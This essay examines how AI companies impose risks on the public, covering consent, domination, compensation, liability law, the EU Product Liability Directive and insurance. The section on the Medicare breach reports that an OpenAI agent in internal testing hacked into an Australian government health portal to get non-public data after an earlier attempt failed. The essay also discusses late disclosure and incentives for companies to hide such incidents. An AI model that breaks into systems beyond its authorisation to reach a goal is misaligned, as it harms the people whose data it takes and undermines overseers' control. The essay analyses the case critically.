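In medicine, consent is valid only if the patient is able to decide, has the relevant information and chooses freely. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that these conditions are not met when companies train AI on personal data. A voice actor who records audiobooks can't foresee everything a model might generate in their voice, and can't easily remove the recordings from a trained model.

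Informed consent is a little easier when the risk is physical. A robotaxi passenger knows roughly what a crash is and can stop using the service. But the company can update the software at any time, so a passenger who accepted the terms in March may be riding in a different system by April. Clicking "I agree" is therefore weak evidence of informed consent, though the passenger at least chose the ride and benefits from it, unlike a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car.

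The company can't ask every pedestrian for consent, because some are visitors or small children, and a single refusal would produce the stalemate that Hansson warned of. It is more realistic to ask the 1,000 villagers beside the AI-run chemical plant. Each villager bears a risk valued at $30,000 a year, so the owner could offer each of them that amount for a total of $30 million, out of the $200 million that the plant saves the country. Even then, one villager could hold out for most of the saving, and a poor villager might accept too little because they need money for rent.

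Philosophers often turn instead to *hypothetical consent*, which is what people would agree to if asked. It explains why a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone. If I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning that it was valuable, you can't make me sell it at that price on Wednesday. The reasons a person would have had for agreeing are what matter, and hypothetical consent is useful mainly because it directs attention to them rather than to the average.

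Hypothetical consent also depends on what the imagined person knows. A driver who didn't know whether they were careful or dangerous would accept a universal switch to the invented automated car because it lowers the average risk, but a driver who knew they were careful might refuse. Hypothetical consent therefore can't settle which baseline to use by itself, because someone must first decide what the imagined person knows.

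### Being subject to someone else's decision

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) judge whether imposing a risk is wrong by looking at the relationship between the people involved, asking who decides, who benefits and who is exposed. When Microsoft promised to pay the legal costs of users whose work with its AI tools infringed copyright, it made the decision and took on the risk itself. By contrast, a robotaxi company makes the decision and profits from it, while pedestrians are exposed to the risk.

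Douglas and colleagues draw on Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, in which imposing a risk amounts to *domination* when the exposed person depends on the decision-maker, has less power, and can't limit or control how the decision-maker exposes them to risk. Robotaxi passengers depend on the company, but they chose the ride and the company is accountable to them. Other road users can't keep the cars off their streets except by campaigning for a ban, and beyond traffic law they have no control over how the cars behave.

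On this view, a company can wrong pedestrians without hurting any of them, and even while making them safer. Suppose its self-driving cars halve pedestrian deaths, but the company can make the cars drive more aggressively whenever it likes. The pedestrians are safer than before, but their safety still depends on what the company chooses to do.

A company can change how thousands of cars behave with one update, which no human driver can do, and people who drive and walk in the same town endanger one another roughly equally. These differences answer the objection that human drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission either. I think the argument's proposed remedy is weaker. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a developer's ethical obligations help keep dependence from becoming domination. But a company that restrains itself only because it wants to can change its mind, so somebody else has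 to enforce the rules.

Even with enforcement, people need a limit on risk as well as freedom from domination. A regulator could hold proper hearings and approve a dangerous car, and many people could die without anyone having been dominated.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Its task was to research medical spending, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency. The agent was running inside OpenAI, without the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents that a minister released to parliament.

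OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, at least 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived, so the government caused some of the delay. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

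Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" while describing its direct effects as minor. Such strong condemnation of a minor harm makes more sense if part of the wrong was that a foreign company exposed Australians to a risk they had no say in, and left them unable to respond because they didn't know about it.

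OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. This happened before deployment, so a rule that applies only at release might not have helped.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised and promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force. That is a kind of compensation, but the company chose its amount and form. The government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly. A review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct.

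### Nozick on paying afterwards

If a company can't get consent in advance, perhaps it can impose the risk and pay for the damage. The philosopher Robert Nozick examined this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he distinguished three policies toward a risky activity: ban it, allow it if the person responsible pays those who are harmed, or allow it if that person pays everyone exposed to the risk.

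Nozick saw two problems with letting people violate others' rights and pay later. The first is fear. If anyone could break your arm for a fee, you would worry even in years when nobody did, and no single attacker would owe you for the worry. The second is that full compensation only leaves the victim as well off as before, so the other side keeps the whole gain. At $30,000 a year, the villagers would break even while the rest of the country kept $170 million. In a voluntary deal, the villagers could have bargained for a share of that.

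He didn't conclude that every risk should be banned. People who ban a risky activity for their own safety may owe something to those the ban disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who isn't allowed to drive.

Compensating people after they are harmed fails most clearly when they die, since the money goes to their heirs. Paying everyone exposed to the risk beforehand avoids this problem, but the right amount is hard to find. The $3 million figure is based on what people want for accepting small risks, and a villager facing a 1 in 100 chance of death each year could reasonably demand far more than the $30,000 a year it implies.

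Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent damage that exceeds what it owns. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million a year but the developer's by only $50 million, so a developer that considers only its own costs won't buy it. If the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

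### The baselines inside liability law

When an injured person sues for negligence, the court's baseline is the risk that would have remained if the defendant had taken reasonable care. A developer that skipped a test any careful developer would have run is liable for the harm the test would have prevented. If the developer took reasonable care, the victim bears the loss, however dangerous the product was.

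Product liability law judges a product against the safety that people may expect from it, so a careful manufacturer can still owe compensation. Under both approaches, the maker of the hypothetical automated car couldn't defeat a claim by pointing to the 480 lives the car saves each year, because a court looks at the driver who died.

The claimant must also prove causation, where the population's background risk matters again. Courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not. Walker cites the litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces used in Vietnam. The judge reasoned that if exposure caused no more cases of a cancer than occurred anyway, almost no one with that cancer could show that the herbicide had caused it.

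Suppose that 10 in 100,000 people develop psychosis each year, and that a chatbot raises the rate to 15 in 100,000 among its million users. The chatbot then caused 50 of the 150 cases. But each patient had a two-in-three chance of being someone who would have fallen ill anyway, so without better evidence about individual cases, none of them can show that the chatbot probably caused their illness, and the company pays nobody. If the rate rose to 21 in 100,000, the company would have to pay all 210 patients, including 100 who would have fallen ill without the chatbot.

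If the company paid each of the 150 patients a third of their losses, it would pay the right total. Some American courts have moved partway towards this in medical cases. Walker describes a court that let a claim go to trial after a missed cancer diagnosis cut a patient's chance of survival by 14 percentage points, although that chance had been below 50% from the start.

### The new European rules

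The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The final text from the Council of the European Union counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, including when the modification results from an AI system's continued learning.

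A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The expectations are those of the public at large, not of the particular victim, though courts also consider the needs of the intended users and foreseeable misuse, such as misuse by a child. Warnings can't make a defective product safe. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms, so a user who accepted them can still claim compensation.

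A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. For example, an automated car that causes 8 deaths per billion kilometres isn't defective just because a rival causes 6. But a court still has to decide whether the public may expect an automated car to be as safe as an average driver or a careful one, and the Directive doesn't set a number.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be nearly impossible for someone who can't inspect the model. Several rules make this easier:

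- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses.
- It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

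The company can rebut each presumption. A patient with a one in three chance of having been harmed by the chatbot would probably still lose the case, because one in three doesn't count as "likely".

The most important defence for AI developers is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under the company's control. Developers often can't explain why a model failed, so this defence could excuse many failures. But the test is objective, so a developer's own ignorance isn't enough. According to the preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. Member states may also remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

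Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They can't use this defence when the defect came from software they still control, or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update.

The Directive compensates only natural persons, and it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people don't use professionally. If an agent broke into a European health portal and read confidential files without destroying or corrupting anything, nobody would have a claim under the Directive, though data protection law might provide one.

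### When no single company made the difference

Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spent a career at five asbestos mines. Exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer, and none of the mines protected its workers. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even without its asbestos, because the other four mines were more than enough, so under a but-for test none of the five added to the harm.

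Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each company liable, because otherwise each could escape liability by pointing to the others' carelessness and the worker would get nothing. Walker describes a related American test, under which a defendant pays if its conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm, even if another cause would have been enough to produce it.

The same reasoning would apply if someone used several chatbots to make fake sexual images of a person when any one of them would have been enough. A company that pointed to its competitors' models to show that it added no risk could still have to pay the victim. Under the Directive, companies that are liable for the same damage can each owe the full amount, and one that pays can seek a contribution from the others. If one is bankrupt, the other defendants bear the loss instead of the victim. The Directive doesn't define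 the causal link, though, so national courts still have to resolve the asbestos problem.

### Charging the harm to those who profit

Lawsuits are slow, and many victims never bring one. A *no-fault fund* pays victims without requiring proof of a defect or carelessness. The United States compensates people for injuries from routine vaccines this way, using a tax on each dose. The Directive allows member states to use such schemes when no company is liable or the liable company cannot pay, preferably without public money. But a flat levy gives companies little reason to improve. If two chatbot companies pay the same amount per user and one harms ten times as many users, the safer company subsidises the other. The levy would have to rise with each company's record of harm.

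*Compulsory insurance* makes that adjustment through the premium. If the maker of the automated car had to insure every rider's life for $3 million, the yearly cost would be about $270 per car. A well-informed average driver would still gain by switching, because their own risk is valued at $450 a year on the same scale. The premium therefore need not penalize a product that saves lives, even though people who drive themselves usually have no insurance against their own deaths. A careful driver, whose own risk is valued at $180, would see that the car is less safe for them.

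Insurers need accident records to set a price, and a new AI system has none. They also rely on losses not happening all at once, but one faulty update could crash a whole fleet. American nuclear operators partly address this by carrying their own insurance and also contributing to a shared pool after a large accident. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. AI developers could do the same, but no pool could cover the worst cases.

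Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that came close to an uninsurable disaster. The developer with $100 billion in assets leaves $900 million of expected damage uncovered each year. If it averages two near misses a year, charging it an extra $450 million for each would cover that amount. The safeguard that halves the risk would then be worth buying, provided it also halves the number of near misses.

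That proviso is hard to meet, because nobody knows which minor incidents share their causes with a catastrophe, and a court would have to estimate the catastrophe's probability to set the charge. Near-miss liability also gives companies a reason to hide incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its own records, and a company facing a $450 million charge might prefer not to look. If outsiders would discover a hidden incident one time in four, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $1.8 billion to make reporting worthwhile. I'd start with compulsory insurance for ordinary accidents and a fund for victims it doesn't cover, and add near-miss charges only once reporting is reliable.

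### Who sets the baseline

The company knows the most about its system and has the strongest reason to choose a lenient comparison. Internal checks only partly address this problem. Anthropic's board, for example, has to approve a comparison with competitors only when that comparison plays a major role in the decision.

A regulator can choose the baseline before anyone is hurt and apply it to every company. But the regulator depends on what companies report, and Australian officials could do nothing about the portal during the weeks when only OpenAI knew.

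Courts act later than regulators and consider one injured person at a time, as in the lawsuits over vulnerable chatbot users. They can force a company to hand over documents, which may reveal more than its published reports did. They can't easily judge a whole technology, because the people it saved don't appear in court. The Directive has courts take safety regulations into account, but a company that complied with them can still lose.

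The people exposed to a system's risks know what they use a street for and what they would give up to make it safer, even if they rarely know the system's failure rate. They can also judge, without statistics, whether an automated car should match an average driver or a careful one. So a regulator could ask them to choose that standard, while the company supplies the measurements and outside experts check the company's figures.

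This works best when everyone at risk lives under the same government. Australians had no vote on the American laws that governed OpenAI's tests.
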